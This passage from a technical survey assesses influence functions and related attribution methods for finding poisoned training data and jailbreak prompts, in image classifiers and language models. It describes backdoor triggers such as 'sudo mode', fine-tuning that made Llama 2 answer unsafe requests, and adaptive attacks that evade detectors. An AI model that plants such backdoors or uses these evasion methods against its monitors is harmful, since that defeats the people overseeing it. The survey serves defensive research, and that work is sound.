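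The first experiments used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the estimates for a network with one hidden layer had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without it, the correlation was 0.51. Weight decay adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, so the inverse Hessian magnifies flat directions less. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation, while the largest curvature of the loss rose.

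For larger networks, they took a test input, found the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and retrained without each one. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the test input with the highest loss and for one with a median loss:

| Dataset | Network | Highest loss | Median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
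| | LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| | VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| | VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| | VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| | VGG14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The estimates are generally worse for deeper networks, and weight decay does not reliably improve them. Three of the five CIFAR-10 networks had better estimates without it. Each correlation also comes from one test input and 40 training images. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, about one correlation in 20 would lie beyond ±0.31, so chance may explain many of the differences between the deeper networks.

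Reliability depends as much on the test input as on the network. For the small MNIST network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test inputs. It was much higher for the 100 most influential training images than for those around the 30th percentile of influence. This pattern helps detectors, since they use only the extremes of the list.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between the estimated changes in loss and those measured by retraining were below 0.15 for two test images. Basu and colleagues then trained the network for two more passes without removing anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image from so many probably changes the loss by far less, so retraining could not show whether the estimates were right.

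### Is retraining the right yardstick?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano et al. (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, even though the largest curvature again rose with both. They attribute the earlier finding to a lack of statistical testing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the correlation fell sharply as networks became larger.

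The two Iris experiments may not be comparable. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the earlier layers fixed, the loss has no local minima that aren't global, so adding layers should harm the estimates less than in a test that covers the whole network.

Epifano and colleagues also question how researchers measure accuracy, because influence estimates can have a high Spearman correlation with the true changes in loss and still contain large errors. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimated and true changes match closely apart from their scale, and in the other they differ greatly.

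Epifano and colleagues also object to a shortcut in retraining. Researchers usually remove an example and continue training from the finished network, because retraining from scratch takes too much computation. The test loss then settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST. The jump suggests that the network had left its original minimum, whereas influence functions describe only small movements around that minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations with the shortcut and with retraining from scratch, but both measures could still be noisy. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the failed tests are not evidence that the explanations are wrong.

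Bae and colleagues (2022) studied what influence functions actually estimate. According to the summary in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), they found that influence estimates differ from the results of retraining for several reasons, including the starting point of retraining, damping, incomplete training and solver errors. In practice, the estimates often resemble a "proximal Bregman response function", which describes how the network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on the other examples, close to their current values. Retraining from scratch imposes no such restriction.

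This may be the more useful question for a detector, because a defender applies NNIF to the network they have deployed and doesn't need to know what another network would have learned.

### Simplified curvature

Even if the formula is right, nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Hong and colleagues measured how much each common simplification of the Hessian reduces accuracy, using small fully connected networks and 1,797 eight-by-eight-pixel images of handwritten digits. For every setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the results.

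They applied four simplifications in turn, ending with K-FAC, an older version of EK-FAC that leaves out the correction of the eigenvalues. The table shows each step's share of the total loss in accuracy, in per cent, for a network with eight layers:

| Simplification | After 10 training passes | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| No links between layers | 13 | 26 | 47 |
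| Two smaller matrices per layer (EK-FAC) | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18 | 24 | 39 |

The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out a term that contains the network's prediction errors. These errors are large early in training and close to zero at the end, so the omission matters much less in a trained network. After 1,000 passes through the training data, ignoring the links between layers harms the influence estimates more than any other approximation. These links account for more of the curvature in deeper networks.

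The size of the error in the matrix does not reliably predict how much accuracy is lost. After 10 passes, the switch to Gauss–Newton caused only 3.5% of the total error in the matrix but 72% of the loss in accuracy. Still, more accurate matrices generally gave better influence scores. The differences between methods shrank near the end of training.

These networks are tiny, and Hong and colleagues warn that the methods may rank differently in convolutional networks or transformers. If the ranking holds there, Δ-Influence, which uses EK-FAC, avoids the loss from uncorrected eigenvalues but still ignores the links between layers. NNIF's released code runs so few solver steps that the test gradient barely changes, which puts it outside the range Hong and colleagues tested.

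Iterative solvers add further error. Basu and colleagues found that, on Iris, iterative estimates agreed with retraining only slightly less well than estimates using the exact Hessian. The gap was wider in deeper networks.

### Randomness in training

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Removing an example therefore changes the distribution of networks that training might produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that a low correlation between influence estimates and retraining results need not mean that the estimates are bad.

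Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that the loss on a test input has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, and that removing one example shifts the average loss by 0.001. A researcher would need 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to make the shift twice as large as its standard error.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also explain why influence functions might work in deep networks at all. They start from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. Let r be the change in the parameters per unit of weight taken away from an example. With the learning rate η, the Hessian H and the example's gradient g, each step updates it on average to

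r ← (I − ηH) r + ηg

where I is the identity matrix. The update stops changing r when ηHr = ηg, so r settles at H⁻¹g, which is the influence formula.

For the first of the three points, g is 0.667 and H is 2. If the slope is already at its best value and η is 0.1, r rises from 0 to 0.067, 0.12 and 0.163 in the first three steps, reaches 0.298 after ten, and approaches 0.333. An influence function therefore estimates the effect after long training, and overstates it if training stops early.

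This argument requires the learning rate to fall suitably over time and the network to settle in a local minimum, but the loss can have more than one minimum. The influence formula misses any movement along directions in which the loss is completely flat. On a concrete-strength prediction task, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher for small learning rates.

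Researchers usually handle randomness in training by averaging influence scores over several trained networks, but an average can hide some effects. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing the point next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A defender who looks only at average effects could miss a poison that works in some training runs and fails in others.

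### A formula for the wrong optimiser

Methods that add up an example's effects over the course of training depend on the rule that updates the parameters. Most assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, but many networks are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another of 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both about equally far. For a network trained with AdamW, a formula based on SGD therefore greatly underestimates the influence of an example that acts mainly through the second parameter.

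Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared it with the standard one. To measure the true effect, they left an example out of a single training step and repeated the rest of the training in the same order, which avoids most of the randomness. The Spearman correlations for two networks trained on MNIST were:

| Network | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
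|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The AdamW formula is better in every row, and it also improved the scores for two language models. But at the highest learning rate both formulas are nearly useless. They treat the effect of omitting an example as linear at each step, and the errors grow with the step size and the number of steps that follow. Estimates are therefore more reliable for examples used near the end of training. Deng and colleagues derived a measure of the likely error that needs no retraining. It correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a defender could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

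The optimiser matters less for ordinary influence functions if training reaches a minimum, because the formula describes the minimum and not the path to it. GAS is the poison detector most exposed to the optimiser's effect, because it sums gradient similarities from several points in training. Dividing each gradient by its length doesn't solve the problem, because AdamW rescales every parameter separately. Deng and colleagues did not test GAS, so the size of the effect on it is unknown.

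### The same examples at the top of every list

Bacha and George got disappointing results when they applied influence functions to photographs. Mislabelled or unusual training examples with a high loss often get the highest influence scores, and the same examples rank near the top for many different test inputs. Bacha and George cite two earlier studies that reported the same problem.

The cause is the length of the training example's gradient, which is the same for every test input. Only the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which GAS uses, shows how relevant the example is to a particular input. In the following invented case, which leaves out the inverse Hessian, the test input is a photograph of a cat:

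| Training example | Gradient length | Cosine | Length × cosine | Cosine ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled photograph | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.002 |
| Similar cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Very well fitted cat | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 20 |

The mislabelled photograph has the highest ordinary score. If its cosine with a photograph of a ship were 0.08, its score for that photograph would be 4, and it would still rank first. Ranking by cosine alone puts the similar cat first.

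The score in the last column overcorrects. Bacha and George derive it by asking how the test loss changes when a small step lowers the training example's loss by a fixed amount. An example with a tiny gradient needs a much larger step, so this score favours examples that the network already fits almost perfectly. The cosine lies between the two extremes. Bacha and George chose it partly because it did best on three basic tests in an earlier comparison by Hanawa and colleagues. The tests check whether the scores change when the network's parameters are randomised, and whether the top example belongs to the same class and the same subclass as the test input.

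Unlike ordinary influence, the cosine between gradients does not estimate the effect of removing an example. A mislabelled photograph may affect hundreds of predictions, and ordinary influence would then be correct to list it for each of them. A defender also cannot use the cosine to scan for poison by self-influence, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every training example would get the same score.

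### Small shifts in the training data

An influence score also depends on the rest of the training set, through the Hessian. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, studied how far TRAK scores could change if the training data shifted slightly. A TRAK score is φₜᵀQ⁻¹φ_z, where φ denotes a gradient of the network's output and Q is the covariance matrix of these gradients. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ divides each direction's contribution by the variance of the training gradients along that direction.

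Influence scores are sensitive to small changes in variance along low-variance directions, because each direction's contribution is divided by its variance. Suppose two gradients both have a component of 0.1 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001. That direction contributes (0.1 × 0.1)/0.0001 = 100 to the score. If a few new examples raise the variance to 0.0002, the contribution falls to 50. The same increase in a direction with a variance of 1 would barely change its contribution. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest, so some directions are much more sensitive than others.

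Li and colleagues calculated an interval around each score that covers every shift up to a certain size. They certified the order of two scores if the two intervals did not overlap. They certified no pairs when they measured shifts by straight-line distance, but 68.7% of pairs when they used the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change in a low-variance direction as larger.

Both figures describe the worst possible shift, so neither shows how often rankings change in practice. The rise from 0% to 68.7% comes from the new distance, which excludes many of the shifts that would disturb the TRAK scores most. The scores themselves are the same and no more stable than before. The experiment covered only the last layer, with 5,130 parameters, so it did not measure instability in earlier layers.

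Their formula shows which scores to trust least. The bound on a score's sensitivity grows with the square root of φᵀQ⁻¹φ for the training example and for the test input. This quantity, a form of leverage that Li and colleagues also call self-influence, is high for test inputs unlike the training data. The lists of influential examples may therefore be least stable for unusual inputs, including some adversarial ones. The quantity is also high for mislabelled examples. When Li and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, ranking examples by it detected the changed labels with an AUC of 97.0%.

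### What the errors do to a detector

NNIF uses influence scores only to choose its lists of helpful and harmful examples, so halving every score would not change the lists. Δ-Influence is more sensitive to scale because its threshold is fixed. If a different network or damping constant halved all the scores, a defender would have to halve the threshold too.

Errors that change the influence ranking can change which training examples NNIF selects, but not all of them harm detection. The logistic regression trains on estimates with the same kind of error as those it later receives, so it can adjust to a constant bias. Errors that vary from one input to the next are worse because they add noise to the distances.

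Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates varied between test inputs and was usually higher for the test input with the highest loss. This is a concern for NNIF because it uses the predicted label, which gives most inputs a low loss, including confident adversarial examples. The detector therefore often relies on less accurate estimates.

Even so, NNIF detected most attacks on a 34-layer network with a solver that took only five steps per test image, so its success evidently doesn't depend on accurately predicting the effects of retraining. The estimation errors do weaken the explanation that the prediction depends on the listed examples. None of the studies of estimation error included a detector of adversarial examples, so it is unknown whether better estimates would raise NNIF's AUC.

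In poisoned data, influence functions most underestimate the effects of isolated examples with high leverage, such as a single mislabelled image unlike any other. A scan can still find these examples. In the data set of three points, the third point's self-influence is four times the first's, while the true rise in its own loss after removal is 18 times the first's. The formula understates how much the third point stands out but still ranks it highest. The error does more harm if a defender uses the predicted effect to decide whether an example could have caused an attack, because a poison that did cause it might seem too weak.

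Correcting for leverage would do little to reveal groups of poisons that share a trigger, such as the 20 of which influence functions found only two. Each poison in such a group has low leverage, so its leave-one-out estimate may already be accurate.

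## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Researchers can now compute influence scores for language models with billions of parameters, but it is less clear whether the scores help find poisoned text. In one direct comparison, similarity between hidden representations identified poisoned examples far more reliably than influence functions. Other researchers have had better results by scoring single words, altering the test text or adding a check of meaning, though some of their figures are weaker than they appear.

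### What changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss on a training example is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a few poisoned words may contribute little to the gradient of a long document. A response to a question has no class label, so a defender can't take a label vote among its neighbours. The model computes activations for every token, and researchers often use the last token's activations as the embedding because these activations draw on all the text before it.

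Defenders mostly look for poison in fine-tuning data. Developers first train a model on a vast collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. These examples often come from outside sources, and each one can have a large effect. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 unsafe requests with compliant answers. The share of other unsafe requests that the model answered rose from 0.2% to 91%.

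Fine-tuning can also make influence scores easier to compute. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. With their settings, LoRA trains about 2 million parameters for a Llama 2 model that has 7 billion.

### Influence scores against hidden representations

Li and colleagues tested four ways of tracing a response to training examples, on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral:

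- The Hessian-free method takes the inner product of two gradients.
- LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian, here in ten steps.
- DataInf replaces the inverse of the average Hessian with the average of the inverses for single examples, which are easy to compute.
- RepSim compares the last token's activations in the final layer and uses no gradients.

For the backdoor test, they trained the models to answer unsafe requests that ended in a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", and to refuse the same requests without one. They then traced the models' responses to triggered requests back to training examples, and counted an example as correct if it contained the same trigger. The table shows accuracy followed by coverage, both in per cent. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was correct. If there are k correct examples, coverage is the share of them ranked in the top k.

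| Model | Method | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Hessian-free | 72.0 / 73.0 | 32.7 / 21.4 | 42.6 / 24.8 |
| | LiSSA | 72.0 / 73.1 | 37.0 / 24.1 | 42.6 / 24.9 |
| | DataInf | 73.0 / 76.0 | 52.0 / 35.4 | 26.0 / 26.9 |
| | RepSim | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.1 | 100 / 91.3 |
| Mistral | Hessian-free | 82.0 / 73.3 | 39.0 / 28.2 | 20.0 / 19.2 |
| | LiSSA | 82.0 / 73.2 | 39.0 / 28.3 | 20.0 / 19.3 |
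| | DataInf | 79.0 / 78.9 | 31.0 / 27.6 | 16.3 / 18.4 |
| | RepSim | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 94.6 | 95.7 / 88.9 |

Some of the decline occurs because the test gets harder as triggers are added. Each category had 300 training examples, so if the requests without a trigger count as one category, a random ranking would score 50% with one trigger, 25% with three and 17% with five. With five triggers on Mistral, the influence methods' coverage was within three points of the 17% expected by chance.

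The test may also favour RepSim. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of leaving a poison out of the training data, so "correct" only means that the trigger matches. In their published samples, the same request appears with each trigger and gets nearly the same answer. A poison with a different trigger might therefore help the model produce the answer, but the test would count it as wrong. Finding it would also be useful to a defender, who wants to remove every poison regardless of trigger. And because the triggers come at the end of the request, RepSim's task would be easy if it used the activations at that point.

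A second test avoids these problems. Li and colleagues mixed 20 unsafe examples with 20, 60 or 230 benign ones and traced unsafe answers back to the unsafe examples. With 230 benign examples, RepSim ranked an unsafe example first for 98% of the answers on Llama 2 and 96% on Mistral. The best influence method did so for 7% and 21%. But RepSim's coverage, the share of the 20 unsafe examples that it placed in its top 20, fell to 51% on Llama 2 and 16% (about three examples) on Mistral.

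A third test measured how accurately the methods matched test examples to training examples of the same class. On Llama 2, RepSim's accuracy was 89% for sentences expressing five emotions, while the influence methods reached 27% to 33%. For ten kinds of arithmetic problem, every method scored at least 98%. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method had selected. RepSim's examples produced better models for emotions and for transforming sentences, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is some evidence that RepSim selects useful training data as well as similar text.

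### Do the explanations hold up?

Li and colleagues' first explanation is that damping removes the information in the Hessian. With a damping constant λ, the influence formula uses (H + λI)⁻¹. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned language model has curvature in so few directions that this inverse is close to I/λ. Influence scores would then rank examples in the same order as inner products of gradients, which fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and the Hessian-free method.

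However, the approximation works only in directions where the curvature is small compared with λ. If λ is 0.1, both formulas multiply a direction without curvature by 10. For a direction with a curvature of 10, the correct factor is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, but the approximation still uses 10. A few such directions can matter a lot, because training gradients tend to be large there. Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with random matrices rather than a language model's Hessian. Ten steps of LiSSA may also be too few to move far from the raw gradient, as with NNIF's solver.

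*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, gives some evidence that curvature matters. In its tests on toxic and biased training data, DataInf and EK-FAC, which use curvature, both did better than plain inner products.

The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a clear minimum, which is a known source of error in influence estimates. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high.

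Their third explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it answered unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on unsafe data moved them equally far but raised that rate by 91 percentage points. But an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so two changes of equal size can produce very different scores. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about as far as they would be if their parameters had moved at right angles (0.13 × √2).

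A model they fine-tuned on a mixture of both kinds of data supports their view better. It behaved like the unsafe model, but its parameters were equally far (0.16) from those of the unsafe and benign models. Even so, most of these parameter differences may lie in directions that hardly affect the answers.

Gradient length is another likely cause. With 230 benign examples, the Hessian-free method ranked an unsafe example first for only 0.1% of answers on Llama 2, whereas a random choice would do so 8% of the time. A few benign examples must have topped almost every list, which happens when some training gradients are much longer than the rest. In one case, both LiSSA and the Hessian-free method traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. GAS divides gradients by their length for images, but none of the three influence methods in the comparison does this.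 *DATE-LM* cites earlier findings that inner products of gradients are less stable than cosine similarity in language models. Comparing RepSim with the cosine between gradients would show how much of RepSim's advantage comes from using representations.

### Two later comparisons

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) supports the case for using representations. It poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction examples and traced the backdoor's responses to their source. Methods that use parameter gradients did poorly, which the paper attributes to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples. RepT, which uses gradients with respect to the model's representations, scored nearly 100% on both precision and area under the precision–recall curve. Gradients can therefore be useful for this task if they are taken with respect to representations instead of parameters.

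In *DATE-LM*, attribution methods beat all alternatives at finding unsafe examples from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, in the training data of models with a billion parameters. Removing the 30 highest-ranked unsafe examples and retraining also made the models safer than using the strong alternatives to choose which examples to remove. The training data in this test were uniform, with no added examples of safe behaviour that might confuse the methods. Real fine-tuning data often contain such examples, so the result may not carry over.

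### Reversing the meaning of the test text

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Jiawei Li (2026) looks for poisoned examples whose influence stays the same when the meaning of the test text changes. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples and labelled them as positive, which taught a small T5 model to associate the name with positive sentiment.

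A favourable film review in the training data may support the answer "positive" for a favourable test review. If the defender reverses the test review's meaning, the training review should count against that answer, but a poisoned example should still support it because the model has linked the answer to the name. Δ-Influence makes a similar before-and-after comparison on images, but flags training examples whose influence falls.

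The method has three steps:

1. Use EK-FAC to compute each training example's average influence on a set of test texts.
2. Reverse the meaning of the test texts, for instance by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the start and "!!!" at the end, and compute the influence scores again.
3. Flag training examples whose influence is strong and hardly changes.

The method flagged 653 of the 50,000 examples, and 23 of those were poisons, a precision of 3.5%. A random choice of 653 examples would include about 13 poisons. The method missed the other 977 of the 1,000 poisons. Li describes it as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but chose the 100 test texts that contained the most trigger words, which a defender could not do.

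A second version uses six alterations, including antonyms, added negations and paraphrases. Li tested it on 1,000 film reviews, 3.3% of them poisoned. Flagging the reviews whose influence varied most across the alterations found all the poisoned reviews, with 66% precision. Flagging those that looked suspicious under several kinds of alteration found 91% of the poisoned reviews with no false alarms. When Li set the thresholds on two kinds of alteration and tested on a third, precision averaged 79% and recall 96%.

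These results are much better, but they come from 1,000 examples rather than the original 50,000, so they don't show how much the extra alterations would help on the larger dataset. The reasoning has also changed, since the first version flags influence that stays the same and the second can flag influence that varies. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 95.0%, but missing three of 33 poisons with no false alarms would give 99.7%. Scoring the 1,000 reviews took up to four hours on one graphics processor.

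Li then removed 50 flagged reviews and retrained the model. On the tasks where the attack had worked, the share of positive answers returned to the level of a model trained on clean data. The attack had been fairly mild. On one set of film reviews, it had raised the share of positive answers from 42% to 52%.

The results were more striking for a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Li poisoned 1% of the problems so that the model would answer "James Bond always wins" whenever the name appeared. Only 15 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisons, but after retraining without those 100, the model never gave the planted answer. The training set has about 7,500 problems, so roughly 60 poisons remained. Retraining without 100 random examples would show whether removing those 15 poisons stopped the attack.

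In a test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a simpler threshold on influence found every poisoned example, but with a precision of 5.9%. Since 5% of the data were poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of the training set.

### Scoring tokens instead of documents

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to find training text that makes a model toxic. Nobody had planted this text, but finding it resembles searching for poison because in both cases a small part of a huge dataset causes unwanted behaviour.

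They first tried the standard approach on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters that they trained on a billion tokens of web text. They ranked documents by their average influence on a set of toxic outputs, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

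Their method, IF-Guide, changes the score in two ways. It subtracts each document's influence on harmless outputs, so that common words don't dominate, and it scores every token separately. The score of token j in document i is

S_ij = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_ij)

where g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless outputs. A high score means that training on the token makes toxic output more likely compared with harmless output. If the word "the" has an influence of 5 on both kinds of output, its score is zero. An insult with an influence of 4 on toxic outputs and 0.5 on harmless ones scores 3.5.

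IF-Guide then selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens, starting with the documents that contain the most and highest-scoring ones. During training, it penalises the model for predicting these tokens rather than deleting them, because Coalson and colleagues expected a model to learn from whatever toxic text a filter missed.

With IF-Guide, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5% for a model with a billion parameters. Removing documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged reduced it only to 36%. IF-Guide's advantage comes from both better selection and the penalty, so it can't all be credited to influence scores. However, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 46%. When Coalson and colleagues instead applied the method to existing models through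 further training, accuracy hardly changed.

A defender can compute the scores with a smaller model than the one they want to protect. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on a single H100 processor. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduced the time to 7.5 hours, and the resulting models were about equally non-toxic.

### Influence first, meaning second

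*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* defends text summarisers by using DataInf to rank pairs of documents and summaries and selecting the 20% with the largest absolute influence. From these, it flags pairs whose summary reverses the document's sentiment, adds toxic content, contradicts the facts or describes demographic groups unequally. The experiments covered nine models and six datasets with up to 30,000 fine-tuning pairs.

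With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the first stage kept between 71% and 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack. After the second stage, precision was 86% to 96%. For BART-Large, a summariser, the paper reports a final recall of 93% for poisons that reverse sentiment, although only 86% of them reached the second stage. The second stage can't find poisons that the first has discarded, so the 93% probably refers only to those that reached it.

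On that reading, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would pass through the stages as follows:

| Stage | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| After the influence filter | 860 | 1,140 | 43% |
| After the checks of meaning | 800 | 42 | 95% |

The influence filter discards 87% of the clean pairs, but it also discards 140 poisoned pairs. The semantic checks then discard 96% of the remaining clean pairs and another 60 poisoned pairs.

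The published results don't include the checks of meaning without the influence filter. If the checks were equally accurate on all 10,000 pairs, they would find 930 poisons and flag about 330 clean pairs, for a precision of 74%. Adding the influence filter would raise precision to 95% but reduce recall from 93% to 80%. Running a sentiment classifier on every summary should take less computation than calculating every gradient, so the filter's main benefit would be fewer false alarms. The checks also have to suit the attack, because a poison that changes something else about the summaries could pass all four.

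An attacker who spread the poisons evenly across high, medium and low influence reduced the reported recall from 90% to 74%. If the 74% also covers only the pairs that reached the second stage, the true recall is much lower, because most of these poisons would fall outside the top 20%.

After detection, the defence adjusts the model to raise its loss on the flagged pairs. This removed the unwanted behaviour in 85% of cases on average and took 14 minutes. Retraining without the flagged pairs removed it in every case and took 18 minutes, so adjusting the model instead saves little time for models of this size.

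### Screening a million examples

The most recent results suggest that gradients can reveal links that are hard to see in the text. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They compared the gradients of 12,000 code examples, half of them insecure, with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The gradients of insecure examples tended to be more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUC of 86.5% for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model.

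Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies *LoRIF* by leaving out the inverse Hessian and using gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. It processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rates, in per cent, were:

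| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Removing the 20% of examples whose content the language model rated least safe made little difference. Reddy and colleagues also argue that embedding-space methods such as activation clustering and the label vote suit poisons that share a label and form a separate cluster, and that insecure code does neither. But RepSim needs no labels or clusters, and none of the filters they compared on Tulu 3 used similarity between representations, so it remains unclear whether this task requires gradients.

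### Hostile prompts at test time

For language models, the closest counterpart to an adversarial image is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, detect jailbreaks with neighbour ranks much like those in NNIF, but without influence scores.

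The MTK detector compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their last-token activations are to the prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all benign, and 35.5 if 30 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one. A benign prompt should have a low average at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to start near malicious prompts and move towards benign ones in later layers. An anomaly detector learns the usual sequence of averages from benign prompts and flags unusual ones, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

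On Llama 2, MTK had an average AUC of 94% across ten attacks. Against the GCG attack, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. GradSafe, a detector based on a prompt's gradients, caught 71% of the jailbreaks while flagging 4% of the ordinary prompts and 9% of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack for each detector. Under these attacks, GradSafe caught 12% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, another language model, while MTK caught 76% and 85%. Because ranks have no useful gradient, they attacked MTK by reducing the prompt's distance to benign examples and increasing its distance to malicious ones. This substitute was better aimed than the one in the adaptive test of NNIF, which drew images towards the wrong examples. But MTK's developers designed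 the attack themselves, and a stronger one might succeed more often.
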